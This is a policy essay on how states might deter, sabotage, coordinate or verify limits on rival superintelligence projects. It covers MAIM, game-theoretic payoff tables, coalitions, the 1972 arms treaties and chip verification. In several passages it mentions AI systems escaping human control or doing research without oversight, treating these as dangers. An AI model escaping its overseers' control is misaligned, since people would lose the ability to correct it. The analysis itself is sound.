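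They also disagree about who the aggressor is. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that those words better describe a bid for total dominance and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attacks on such projects to become more acceptable as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may shift that way, but Delaney doubts that China would rethink its policy in time.

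Gradual escalation makes the threat of the first steps more credible, but those steps also do the least damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. Abecassis thinks an attack on AI chips would have to work on even more varied equipment, and that operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. Missiles would do more damage, but an attacker that threatens a nuclear power with them risks retaliation.

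Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects secretly, and both projects continued more slowly. He has yet to see a scenario in which espionage, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players risk nothing by carrying on. Still, mutual sabotage that slows both projects without stopping either seems at least as plausible as the stable deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

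### Where to draw the red line

Critics also say that no single moment would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a state can move towards superintelligence in steps too small to start a war over. It might add some chips one month and run a slightly larger training job the next. If AI does a little more of a laboratory's research each year, rival states will also struggle to say when the research became fully automated.

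Abecassis thinks a red line at full automation comes far too late. A company could use AI programmers for ordinary software and then switch them to AI research, leaving rivals little time to respond. A limit on earlier capabilities is also hard to enforce, because a model that improves at programming in general also improves at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how well their next model will do a particular task, and they can improve it a lot after the main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, where it would face the observation problem Arnold described in AI Frontiers.

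Hendrycks and colleagues say states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular. A state cannot enforce a limit it cannot check, so threatening to enforce it gives little leverage to demand inspections. The state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI. That would be a much more aggressive policy, and the state would need to carefully check any openness it gained by force.

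Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with a vague limit and clarify it through talks. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show that the target has gone too far. Delaney compares this to NATO, which has never said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a member shoots it down. Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. The comparison is reasonable, but a jet shows up on radar and everyone knows where the border is. With a vague limit on AI research, states would be unsure of both the limit and what their rivals are doing.

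MIRI prefers much earlier red lines, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can check these more easily, and sabotage would have a better chance of working. But the world would lose or delay some of AI's benefits. The United States and China also already have huge concentrations of chips, so a limit on them would require both countries to reverse course. These red lines have therefore mostly become demands for what Schelling calls compellence, rather than deterrence.

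Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry most about how this uncertainty would affect leaders. They imagine each side watching the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and ready to attack at the first bad sign. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are largely right, since governments would spy on each other and prepare attacks even without a declared policy. But declaring one adds some pressure. A government that has announced a red line will look weak if it ignores a suspected breach, so it may act on evidence it would otherwise have considered too thin.

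### What the target gains by giving in

A state may also ignore a threat it fully believes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that halting AI development is about as bad for a state as suffering an attack, because it loses the programme either way. It might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let S be what the state gets if its project succeeds, H what it gets if it halts, and K what it gets if sabotage ends the project. Let m be the chance that sabotage succeeds. Halting is the better choice only if

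m > (S − H) / (S − K).

As an invented example, suppose a state values success at 1,000 and falling behind its rival at −500. A sabotaged project also wastes 100 of investment, so K, the payoff if sabotage succeeds, is −600. If the rival continues its own project regardless, H, the payoff from halting, is −500, and halting is worthwhile only if sabotage has at least a 94% chance of success. The rival can lower that threshold by threatening wider punishment, which would reduce K by another 2,000, or by promising to halt its own project too, which might raise H to 300.

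| Chance of success that sabotage needs | Sabotage alone | Sabotage and wider punishment |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker carries on with its own project | 94% | 42% |
| The attacker halts too if the target halts | 44% | 19% |

The first row supports Abecassis, who argues that sabotage which only delays a project is too weak to deter a state that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence. He thinks MAIM would have to rely on wider punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled war. The second row suggests that a promise to halt as well could also strengthen the threat. In this example, the promise reduces the required chance of success about as much as the wider punishment does, without attacking anything else.

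Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it protected its project heavily and also refused to talk, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja's second reply is that the threat can lead to agreements, since states are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason. This reply fits the table better. It also makes MAIM depend on the attacker accepting limits on its own AI, so the threat would enforce mutual restraint instead of replacing it.

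The target still has to believe the promise. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own project. But a state that is behind could sabotage the leader's project and then continue its own. Even if both sides lost their projects, the leader would lose the better one, as in Mueller's comparison with chess.

This makes the follower's threat more believable than the leader's. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, but American leaders would still have to consider Chinese retaliation before attacking. MAIM may therefore hold back the United States more than China, as long as the United States is ahead.

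### Hardening, keeping pace and surviving shocks

Mazarr gives nearly the opposite advice in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that Hendrycks and colleagues misread the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM would make the threat of striking first permanent.

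He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI and on systems escaping control, and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. The proposal centres on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and keep working. This includes protecting and dispersing AI sites, improving the security of power grids and other essential services, training the public, and preparing to operate with damaged systems.

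Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work. The other parts of the plan are meant to make a broken promise less harmful. A state has less reason to fear an attack if it can survive one and still retaliate, and less reason to fear domination if it is close behind in AI.

The plan depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and will take years to change factories and armies. The main danger would then be a series of separate harms, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid. He says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing the competition as gradual, with no decisive defeat approaching. He accepts that both governments might behave differently if one clear threshold appeared.

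Frelinger and Mueller published a similar proposal, the AGI Rideout strategy, in April 2026. They also take the Cold War as a model, and want the United States to be able to withstand the transition whatever course it takes. The United States would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. They say the strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to limit its speed. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to a plan for winning, since it treats resilience and risk management as core parts of competing well.

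These proposals conflict with MAIM over what a rival infers when a state protects its AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja treat drastic hardening as a sign of a bid for dominance. Mueller notes that most measures for protecting AI give a state little power to attack anyone, and he considers many of them safe to adopt. But a government cannot leave an AI project exposed to reassure its rival and also protect it as well as possible.

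Whether resilience provokes a rival depends on what the government protects. Securing a hospital network or water supply threatens nobody, but a buried site for training the most powerful models takes away the rival's main way of stopping them. If China believed that an American site would be out of reach in two years, it would have a reason to attack before then. American planners saw a similarly limited time to act when they considered striking China's nuclear sites. A government that chose resilience would be wise to start with general protection, which is useful in any crisis and does not give its rival a reason to attack early.

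Cost is another difficulty. Mueller expects private companies that are not convinced of the danger to resist measures that make them less efficient. A government could pay companies to adopt these measures or require them by law, but a country that did this alone would still worry about falling behind others.

### Following closely behind the leader

A state that is behind can also stay close to the leader by learning from published work, copying or stealing models, and focusing on using AI well. China might be satisfied with this and might then see sabotage as counterproductive. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could effectively control a superintelligence built by a private company. If so, they would have less reason to fear coming second.

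An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports this approach with the history of weapons. New weapons have usually given their inventors an advantage only until other capable countries built their own. Software is easier to copy than most weapons, so the article predicts that AI capabilities will spread even faster, with no point at which one country has won and little reward for being briefly ahead.

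The argument is strong while progress is fairly steady, but it weakens if AI takes over AI research. A leader who is always six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. These rates are invented, but they show why a gap of only a few months does not reassure Hendrycks and Khoja.

A follower needs to know early whether the gap is about to widen, because by the time it is sure, it may have lost the chance to copy or sabotage the leader's work. China could follow closely for now and keep sabotage in reserve, so the United States can infer little from China's current patience about how China would behave in a crisis.

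### What these strategies leave untouched

Mazarr calls the first part of his plan restraint, but it limits only attacks on AI, not AI development. AGI Rideout does not try to limit the pace of development either, and a follower has to move about as fast as the leader. All three proposals could reduce the danger of war, which would be a large benefit, but they are incomplete responses to AI that humans cannot control.

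Resilience helps with some accidents. Better monitoring might catch a system that is behaving strangely, and a well-protected power grid might limit the damage. Mazarr also includes work on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment) and containing them if they don't (control). Governments can learn from each failure if failures start small, but backup generators and emergency training will be of little use if the first serious failure involves a system far more capable than the people trying to contain it.

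The effort to keep pace may make such a failure more likely. Miles Brundage argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees more danger in a long period when states are unsure what their rivals have. She thinks a faster race could be more stable if it were also more open. Her argument mainly concerns war through miscalculation. It applies less to loss of control, because knowing what a rival has built does not make the system safe.

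A close follower also limits how long a careful leader can pause. If China is three months behind and will not slow down, an American company can spend about three months on extra safety work before China catches up. A larger lead would allow a longer pause, but it would also give China more reason to attack. With a given lead, the leader can pause longer without being overtaken only if the follower slows down too.

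## What a coalition adds against a peer

A state that cannot make a peer slow down by itself might do better if other countries joined it in pressuring the peer, or joined an agreement that the peer had also accepted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the second approach, with the United States and China leading together and checking on each other. A coalition against a peer has a harder task, because the peer has agreed to nothing and will try to break the coalition up.

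### Why three states may do what none would do alone

In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that a few states could probably provide a collective good together even if none was large enough to provide it alone. Theories of hegemony had assumed that states could not act together in this way. As a dominant state declines, a few others become large enough for their contributions to matter, and each can make its own help depend on the others'. Snidal's simple models showed that the decline could even leave the group as a whole better off, with a fairer division of the benefits.

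Suppose three states each value a year's delay to a rival's AI project at 100, and the delay costs 240. One state acting alone would lose 140, and two splitting the cost would lose 20 each, but three would pay 80 each and gain 20 each. If one of the three withdrew, the other two would give up rather than take a loss, and the one that withdrew would lose its gain of 20. Each state therefore has a good reason to stay in.

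A cheaper effort is less stable. If the delay costs 180, each of the three states pays 60 and gains 40. If one withdraws, the other two will continue, because each can pay 90 and still gain 10. The state that left gets the full 100 without paying, so each state would like to be the one that leaves. But if two leave at once, the effort ends, because the third will not pay 180 alone.

The rival can also break up the whole effort by threatening one member with trade losses. When the delay costs 240, a threat of just over 20 is enough. If the members agree to compensate whoever the rival punishes, the rival has to threaten losses of more than 60, the members' combined gain. Such promises are hard to keep, and China has often put trade pressure on countries one at a time, including Australia, Lithuania, South Korea and Canada.

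Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted Snidal's conclusion but thought he had defended it badly, and they offered a different model to support it. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the critics of hegemonic theory had overstated their case.

A later model, from Stone, Slantchev and London's *Choosing How to Cooperate* (2008), is more useful for planning a coalition. In it, a leading state decides how much effort to demand, knowing that some countries will refuse if it asks for too much. A very dominant leader gathers a few partners that each contribute a lot, while a less dominant one gathers more partners that each contribute less. A state trying to hold back a peer would like many partners that all contribute heavily, but if the model is right, it will have to choose between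 more partners and larger contributions from each.

The leader can make membership more attractive by offering benefits only to its partners, such as access to its best AI models and chips. It cannot exclude outsiders from the safety gained by stopping a dangerous project.

### Which instruments work better with partners

Partners help most when they control something the target cannot get elsewhere, as the Dutch do with lithography machines. The United States could not keep those machines out of China just by spending more money, so Dutch cooperation changes the result. Adding more partners would help less, because the most important suppliers have already joined the controls and China is building its own chip industry.

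The same suppliers could do more harm to the American project. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American companies depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea as much as those countries depend on American chips and models. If these suppliers and Taiwan together cut deliveries of new chips by 90%, reaching nine times today's compute would take 24 months longer, the same delay that bombing the factories would cause. But the suppliers would lose their best customers, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection.

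Wider trade sanctions need many participants, because the target will try to sell its goods elsewhere. Suppose a country that buys 20% of the target's exports stops buying them, and the target resells three-quarters of those goods to others. The target loses 5% of its exports. If a coalition that buys 60% stops, and the target can resell only half of those goods, the target loses 30% of its exports, six times as much, although the coalition bought only three times as much as the single country.

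Real coalitions may do worse than this. Stone and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Daniel Drezner, which found that sanctions become less effective when the coalition behind them is large, and they see a conflict here between wide membership and credible enforcement. They also point out that the target's allies, whose size affects how well sanctions work, will not join. For example, China under sanctions could still trade with Russia. A coalition can therefore change how much harm sanctions do, but a government that thinks its survival depends on AI may accept that harm.

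Partners can improve intelligence considerably if their sources are independent. In the earlier example, one agency watched 40 AI sites and suspected 4.8 on average, each with a 19% chance of being the dangerous one. Suppose a second agency is equally accurate, and the coalition suspects only sites that both have picked out. It would then suspect 1.2 sites on average, each with about a 68% chance of being the dangerous one. But the chance of missing the dangerous site would rise from 10% to 19%. Two agencies that study the same photographs would gain much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

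Bases in nearby countries would make it easier for the United States to attack China, which has no comparable bases near the American mainland. Bases might lengthen the delay a little by letting the attacker strike the same targets again, but they mostly reduce the direct cost of the attack. In the first section's example of an attack on a peer, the direct cost is only 50 of a total expected cost of 1,050, so bases that halved it would save 25, even if the bases themselves were free.

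Legitimacy is harder to measure. A coalition that can point to a broken rule may find it easier to keep neutral countries from helping the target, which could make sanctions tighter. But legitimacy would do little to calm the target's government, which would be under attack either way.

### Why partners do not divide the nuclear risk

Forming a coalition against a peer does not reduce its nuclear arsenal. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that a nuclear state can resist coercion over its vital interests, and his argument does not depend on how many countries are doing the coercing.

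In the first section's example, ten states together gained 1,500 from attacking a peer, against an expected loss of 1,050, and eight would have been enough to make the attack worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that the peer's retaliation does the same total damage however many states take part, and that the others can compensate whichever member is hit, which isn't really possible if that member loses its largest cities.

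Suppose instead that the peer would retaliate against every member. Each state would then have a benefit of 150 and a 10% chance of losing 10,000, which is an expected loss of 1,000. Ten states would gain 1,500 in total, but their expected cost would be 10,050, and each new member would increase the net loss. The members would be sure to share only the direct cost of 50, at 5 each.

Retaliation would probably fall between these cases. China might prefer to hit an American ally first, since this would hurt the coalition without attacking the United States. Japan and South Korea are within range of many Chinese missiles that cannot reach America. Washington would then have to decide how much risk to take for its ally. American officials had the same worry about Taiwan in 1964.

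Allied governments understand this danger, so many would refuse to join an open attack. Those that did join would want a say in the timing, and the plan could leak from any of them. An attacker with partners may therefore lose some of the surprise it needs against a target that can quickly move its research.

### Penalties that grow with the offence

In the same collection, Miles Brundage proposes using coalitions more gradually. States would first agree on basic safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, and auditors would check whether projects met them. A state that broke the standards or left the auditing system would face escalating penalties, each with a known trigger.

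The mildest steps would limit access to new chips, chip design tools and large cloud services. Chipmakers might also build chips with a remote off-switch, to use against a state they had confirmed was breaking the rules. The next steps would be tariffs, restrictions on financial transactions, cancelled visas and full trade embargoes, which Brundage thinks would work best if many countries imposed them together. In extreme cases, such as AI doing dangerous research without human oversight, the state would face the threat of security action by "a coalition of compliant states". Brundage also wants rewards for compliance, including preferential access to some technical insights and early access to commercial products.

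Brundage distinguishes this final step from a preemptive attack because the target would have broken a well-defined standard, not merely frightened its rivals. The difference matters because a state that knows the standard can avoid breaking it. Against a peer, though, the distinction helps only if the peer accepted the standard before the crisis began. If Washington and its allies wrote the standard themselves, Beijing would see their action as a preventive attack.

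Each step is also weaker against a peer, for a different reason. An off-switch works only on chips whose maker installed one, so it would not affect Huawei's chips in a Chinese data centre. Embargoes would do real damage, but China could retaliate by cutting off rare earths. The threat of military action is again limited by the peer's nuclear weapons. A country that depends on foreign chips and has no nuclear weapons would be vulnerable to every step, so the scheme is much better suited to enforcing rules on such countries than on the United States or China.

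*The Closing Window* grants that leaders might hesitate to carry out such threats of force, which would weaken deterrence, but argues that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. This is a plausible account of their motives, but their worry would not make a peer's missiles any less dangerous, and even very worried leaders might decide that enforcement was worse than the violation.

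An agreement between the United States and China could bring in their allies, but *The Closing Window* warns that this becomes less likely as more countries stop siding clearly with either. A US-led coalition against China would have the same difficulty, because some of the countries it needed might prefer to deal with both.

### Middle powers that press both leaders

Some proposals call for other countries to pressure both leading AI powers at once. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on a definition of "middle power", though they usually consider military and material strength, regional influence and behaviour in international institutions. In AI, the term usually means advanced economies other than the United States and China.

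Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew new attention to the general idea of a coalition at Davos in January 2026, when he called on democratic middle powers to work together. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues that the European Union would have to play a major part. Rasmussen (2026), in *After the Rupture*, proposes an alliance with seven founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These proposals show who might join a coalition to stop a peer's AI project, though none of them is a plan to do so.

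One detailed draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence without needing either superpower to take part at first. Its members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of their AI services. As outsiders pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly escalate to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. Each superpower might eventually join to avoid being the last one left outside.

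The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This protects the first countries to sign, which would otherwise face retaliation while the coalition was too weak to help them. Rasmussen's seven founding members have about 30% of world output, which easily meets the economic condition, but only about 770 million people, a little over 9% of the world's population. Adding India alone could meet the population condition. Without India, the coalition would need several large countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, which have less control over the supply of chips.

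One clear advantage of pressing both leaders rather than joining either is that one could slow down without simply giving the other the lead, provided the same penalties worked on both. The penalties might not work equally well, because American projects depend more on the coalition's chips and machines, while Chinese projects have had years to prepare for losing them. A boycott meant to treat both countries alike could hold back the United States and let China catch up.

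The United States could also respond by pressuring members one at a time. Brookings expects that even a modest effort by middle powers to reduce their dependence would risk this. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use military alliances to discourage members. Noetra, Japan's new project to develop AI for robots and industry, depends on American permission because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. In June 2026 an American order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

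Middle powers already belong to American-led groups that might limit their freedom to form another. Pax Silica, which works on secure supply chains for AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain as a threat, because a confrontation would do more harm than good.

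Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers bargain harder. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first, and that middle powers should help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to the best AI. If the United States refused, they should be ready to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

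That plan would not slow AI down by itself. Supplying the United States in exchange for access speeds up the American project, and switching to China would speed up the Chinese one. Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause if one country is heading for total dominance, but it expects that the United States might refuse. By then, countries that had built their economies on American AI would lose a lot by cutting themselves off. They would also lose bargaining power as the leader pulled ahead, so they would need to use it before most people had become frightened of superintelligence.

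The supply of chips is the strongest instrument middle powers have, but they can use it to change what either leader can do only if they act together. One supplier alone could easily lose its business to another or give in to American pressure. But even a complete boycott would leave both leaders with the chips they already had.

### A nuclear power with little AI of its own

Russia is the clearest example of a state with nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry. France and Britain also have nuclear weapons, but both are American allies, and Britain draws its missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy. The strike model paper suggests that the leader of a third nuclear power might threaten to attack both the American and Chinese AI projects, to gain time to negotiate while that country's weapons still worked as a deterrent.

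Such a state would have little to fear from sabotage in return, because it has no major AI project to lose. Its threats might also achieve more than those of a leading AI state. In the previous section's example, sabotage needed a 94% chance of success, but only 44% if a rival promised to halt too. A third power that threatened both projects equally could have the same effect without giving up any AI of its own.

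But each leader would have to believe that the other would stop. The third power would also need a good chance of wrecking both projects, and the strike model suggests that even attacks on dozens of sites in one country would delay its project by only a few years. Threatening nuclear attacks on cities would be more frightening but much less believable, since the United States and China could both retaliate.

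Attacking both projects would be harder to justify than attacking one. In the earlier calculation, leaders who saw a 30% chance of being disarmed, and a 20% chance that an attack would prevent it, could accept an added nuclear risk of up to 6%. If either of two projects could disarm them, they would have to stop both. With an independent 20% chance of success against each, the chance of stopping both is 4%, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 1.2%. Attacking two nuclear powers would also add more risk than attacking one.

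Russia can keep its independence without making such threats if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, but Russian leaders may still risk making them if they think he is wrong. A coalition led by either the United States or China would not reassure them. Their most credible demand would be for both projects to slow down together, which would require the American and Chinese governments to reach an agreement.

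## Mutual restraint between the United States and China

The United States and China cannot safely stop each other's AI projects, but each can slow or stop its own. Each might be willing to do so if the other did the same, because both would then face less danger from rushed AI development and neither would fall behind. However, each might do better still by secretly continuing while the other slowed down.

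### Why both could gain and both might cheat

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the problem as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

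The model has no numbers, so the ones below are invented. A is 1,000, B is 200 and x is 25%. Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one.

| | China stays at baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **If the shared cost is 100** | | |
| United States stays at baseline | 600, 600 | 300, 700 |
| United States accelerates | 700, 300 | 500, 500 |
| **If the shared cost is 300** | | |
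| United States stays at baseline | 600, 600 | 100, 500 |
| United States accelerates | 500, 100 | 300, 300 |

With a shared cost of 100, the United States and China each do better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 500 each, although each would have got 600 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

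With a shared cost of 300, neither country wants to accelerate alone. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it should do so too, because its payoff is then 300 instead of 100. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are therefore both stable, and the countries have to coordinate to reach the better one. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from accelerating alone, before counting the shared cost, is larger than c. That gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 200 here.

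Even in the coordination game, a government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 200 divided by c, the shared cost. This threshold is two-thirds if c is 300 and one-fifth if c is 1,000. Better verification makes a government more confident that its rival will hold back, and stronger evidence of danger lowers the threshold.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the risks the same way. If the United States put the shared loss at 300 and China put it at 100, China would accelerate regardless, and the United States, knowing this, would too. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to keep either from accelerating.

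The model also covers only the pace of development. In it, neither country can choose to stop, someone is certain to develop AGI, and AGI built at the baseline pace carries no risk of catastrophe. If a careful project could also lose control of superintelligence, the model understates how much restraint both countries need.

### How repeated choices change the temptation

Governments can change course, so the RAND researchers also model a race in rounds. Each round has a fixed chance that one country develops AGI, which ends the game. Otherwise, both gain an interim benefit from ordinary progress and choose again. The two countries could agree to stay at the baseline, with both accelerating from the next round onwards if either one does.

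This example uses the shared loss of 100 that made cheating worthwhile in a single round, and ignores the interim benefits. A country that cheats gains 200 only if AGI arrives before the other country reacts. It loses 100 either way, because both countries will be racing from then on. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, cheating brings an expected gain of 20 and a loss of 100. If the chance is 60%, the expected gain is 120, so cheating is worthwhile. The same agreement can therefore be stable while AGI looks distant and break down as it comes close.

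Slow detection has a similar effect. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, a state is better off cheating if it can hide the violation for seven rounds, or 21 months if a round is three months. With a 30% chance, two rounds are enough, so inspectors would have to discover the violation in less than six months.

Interim benefits can help sustain mutual restraint. If careful development also produces more useful products, or fewer accidents that turn the public against AI, each country loses something every round by returning to the race. But if both knew which round would be the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

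### The 1972 treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a comparable problem with nuclear missiles. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

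When the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both already had second-strike capability, and neither knew how to build a defence that would protect it from the other's missiles. A partial defence would have encouraged the other side to build more missiles, which cost less than interceptors. The treaty saved both governments money, and they gave up little that they could realistically have had.

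AI has not reached a stalemate of that kind. The United States and China would have to agree on superintelligence while the leader could still hope to escape its rival's power permanently. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, that hope is mostly false and the gap between A and B is smaller than the two countries suppose, so a government that believed him would have less reason to cheat.

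Neither treaty gave either country the right to inspect the other. Each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites and other intelligence, and both promised not to interfere with the counting or deliberately hide launchers. A joint commission dealt with complaints. These arrangements were good enough because missile silos take a long time to build, are visible from orbit and don't look much like anything else.

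A large radar could give early warning of an attack, which both sides accepted, or guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. Satellites could not distinguish between the two, so the negotiators regulated where radars were built. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar that broke this rule, under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

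The freeze on launchers did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads without building more launchers. A freeze on AI chips would have the same weakness. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, a country with a fixed stock of chips would have eight times as much effective compute after three years.

Abraham and colleagues also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year, as an example of rivals restraining themselves, but it is a better example of what can happen without verification. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

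The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. It allowed either party to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001. The treaty did not permit the defences he wanted against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia called the decision a mistake, and the day after the treaty ended it gave up START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. The United States left because it no longer thought it needed the bargain, and Russia, by then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, could do little to dissuade it.

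### The "dead zone" and the AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House and RAND collection that AI is much harder to control than missiles. In earlier work on arms control, they considered how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply its owners build it into the rest of their economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

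Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, and inspecting it would expose other secrets, which puts it in what has been called a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. To find out which, an inspector would have to see the model, its instructions and its users' data. The United States would reveal its military plans and its companies' most valuable property to China. China would reveal the same to the United States, and might also show an enemy which sites to bomb.

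Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as a whole. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on common standards, such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures, so that outsiders could distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for products that met the standards, exclude other products from valuable markets, and help with the costs of compliance.

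The incentives are plausible, since companies already accept expensive standards to win government contracts. But a state gains a military advantage by disguising its best systems as civilian ones, and software is easy to disguise. Separate hardware would be more convincing than a watermark, which the owner could leave out.

A cartel of this kind would also do little about the main danger in this debate. Superintelligence correctly labelled as civilian could still be the most dangerous system in the world, because the company that built it could lose control of it, or the company's government could want to use it as a weapon.

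The dead-zone argument is strongest against rules about what AI is for. A limit on the total number of chips, or on the size of any single training run, would apply to supermarkets and armies alike. Inspectors would not need to know the purpose, just as satellites could detect the Krasnoyarsk radar whatever it was for. But inspectors might still have to distinguish a training run from answering customers' requests, which would require them to know something about how the chips were being used.

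### What inspectors could check

**Chip accounting** would begin at the few factories that make advanced AI chips. Their records could link every new chip to an owner and an address, and inspectors could check serial numbers in data centres against those records. The count would have to be nearly complete. If a country had ten million chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, 200,000 would still be missing, not far short of the 280,000 H200 equivalents in SpaceX's Colossus 2.

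Smuggling in violation of export controls has left the United States unsure how many of its own companies' chips are in China. China could declare those chips under an agreement, but the United States would have no complete list to check the declaration against. It would also need access to the records of Chinese chip factories, whose output outsiders can only estimate.

Location checks could help keep the accounts up to date. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret code only it holds. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive early without extracting the code and putting it in a machine closer to the server.

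Checking the location of chips is further along than most verification methods. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country its chips were in and had demonstrated it privately. Nvidia planned to make the software optional for customers, so a government hiding a data centre would not install it. The check also shows only where a chip is, and a chip at its declared address could be doing forbidden work.

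Inspections have the longest record, though not in AI. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's nuclear bases. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. This is the best precedent for checking compliance without exposing too much. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

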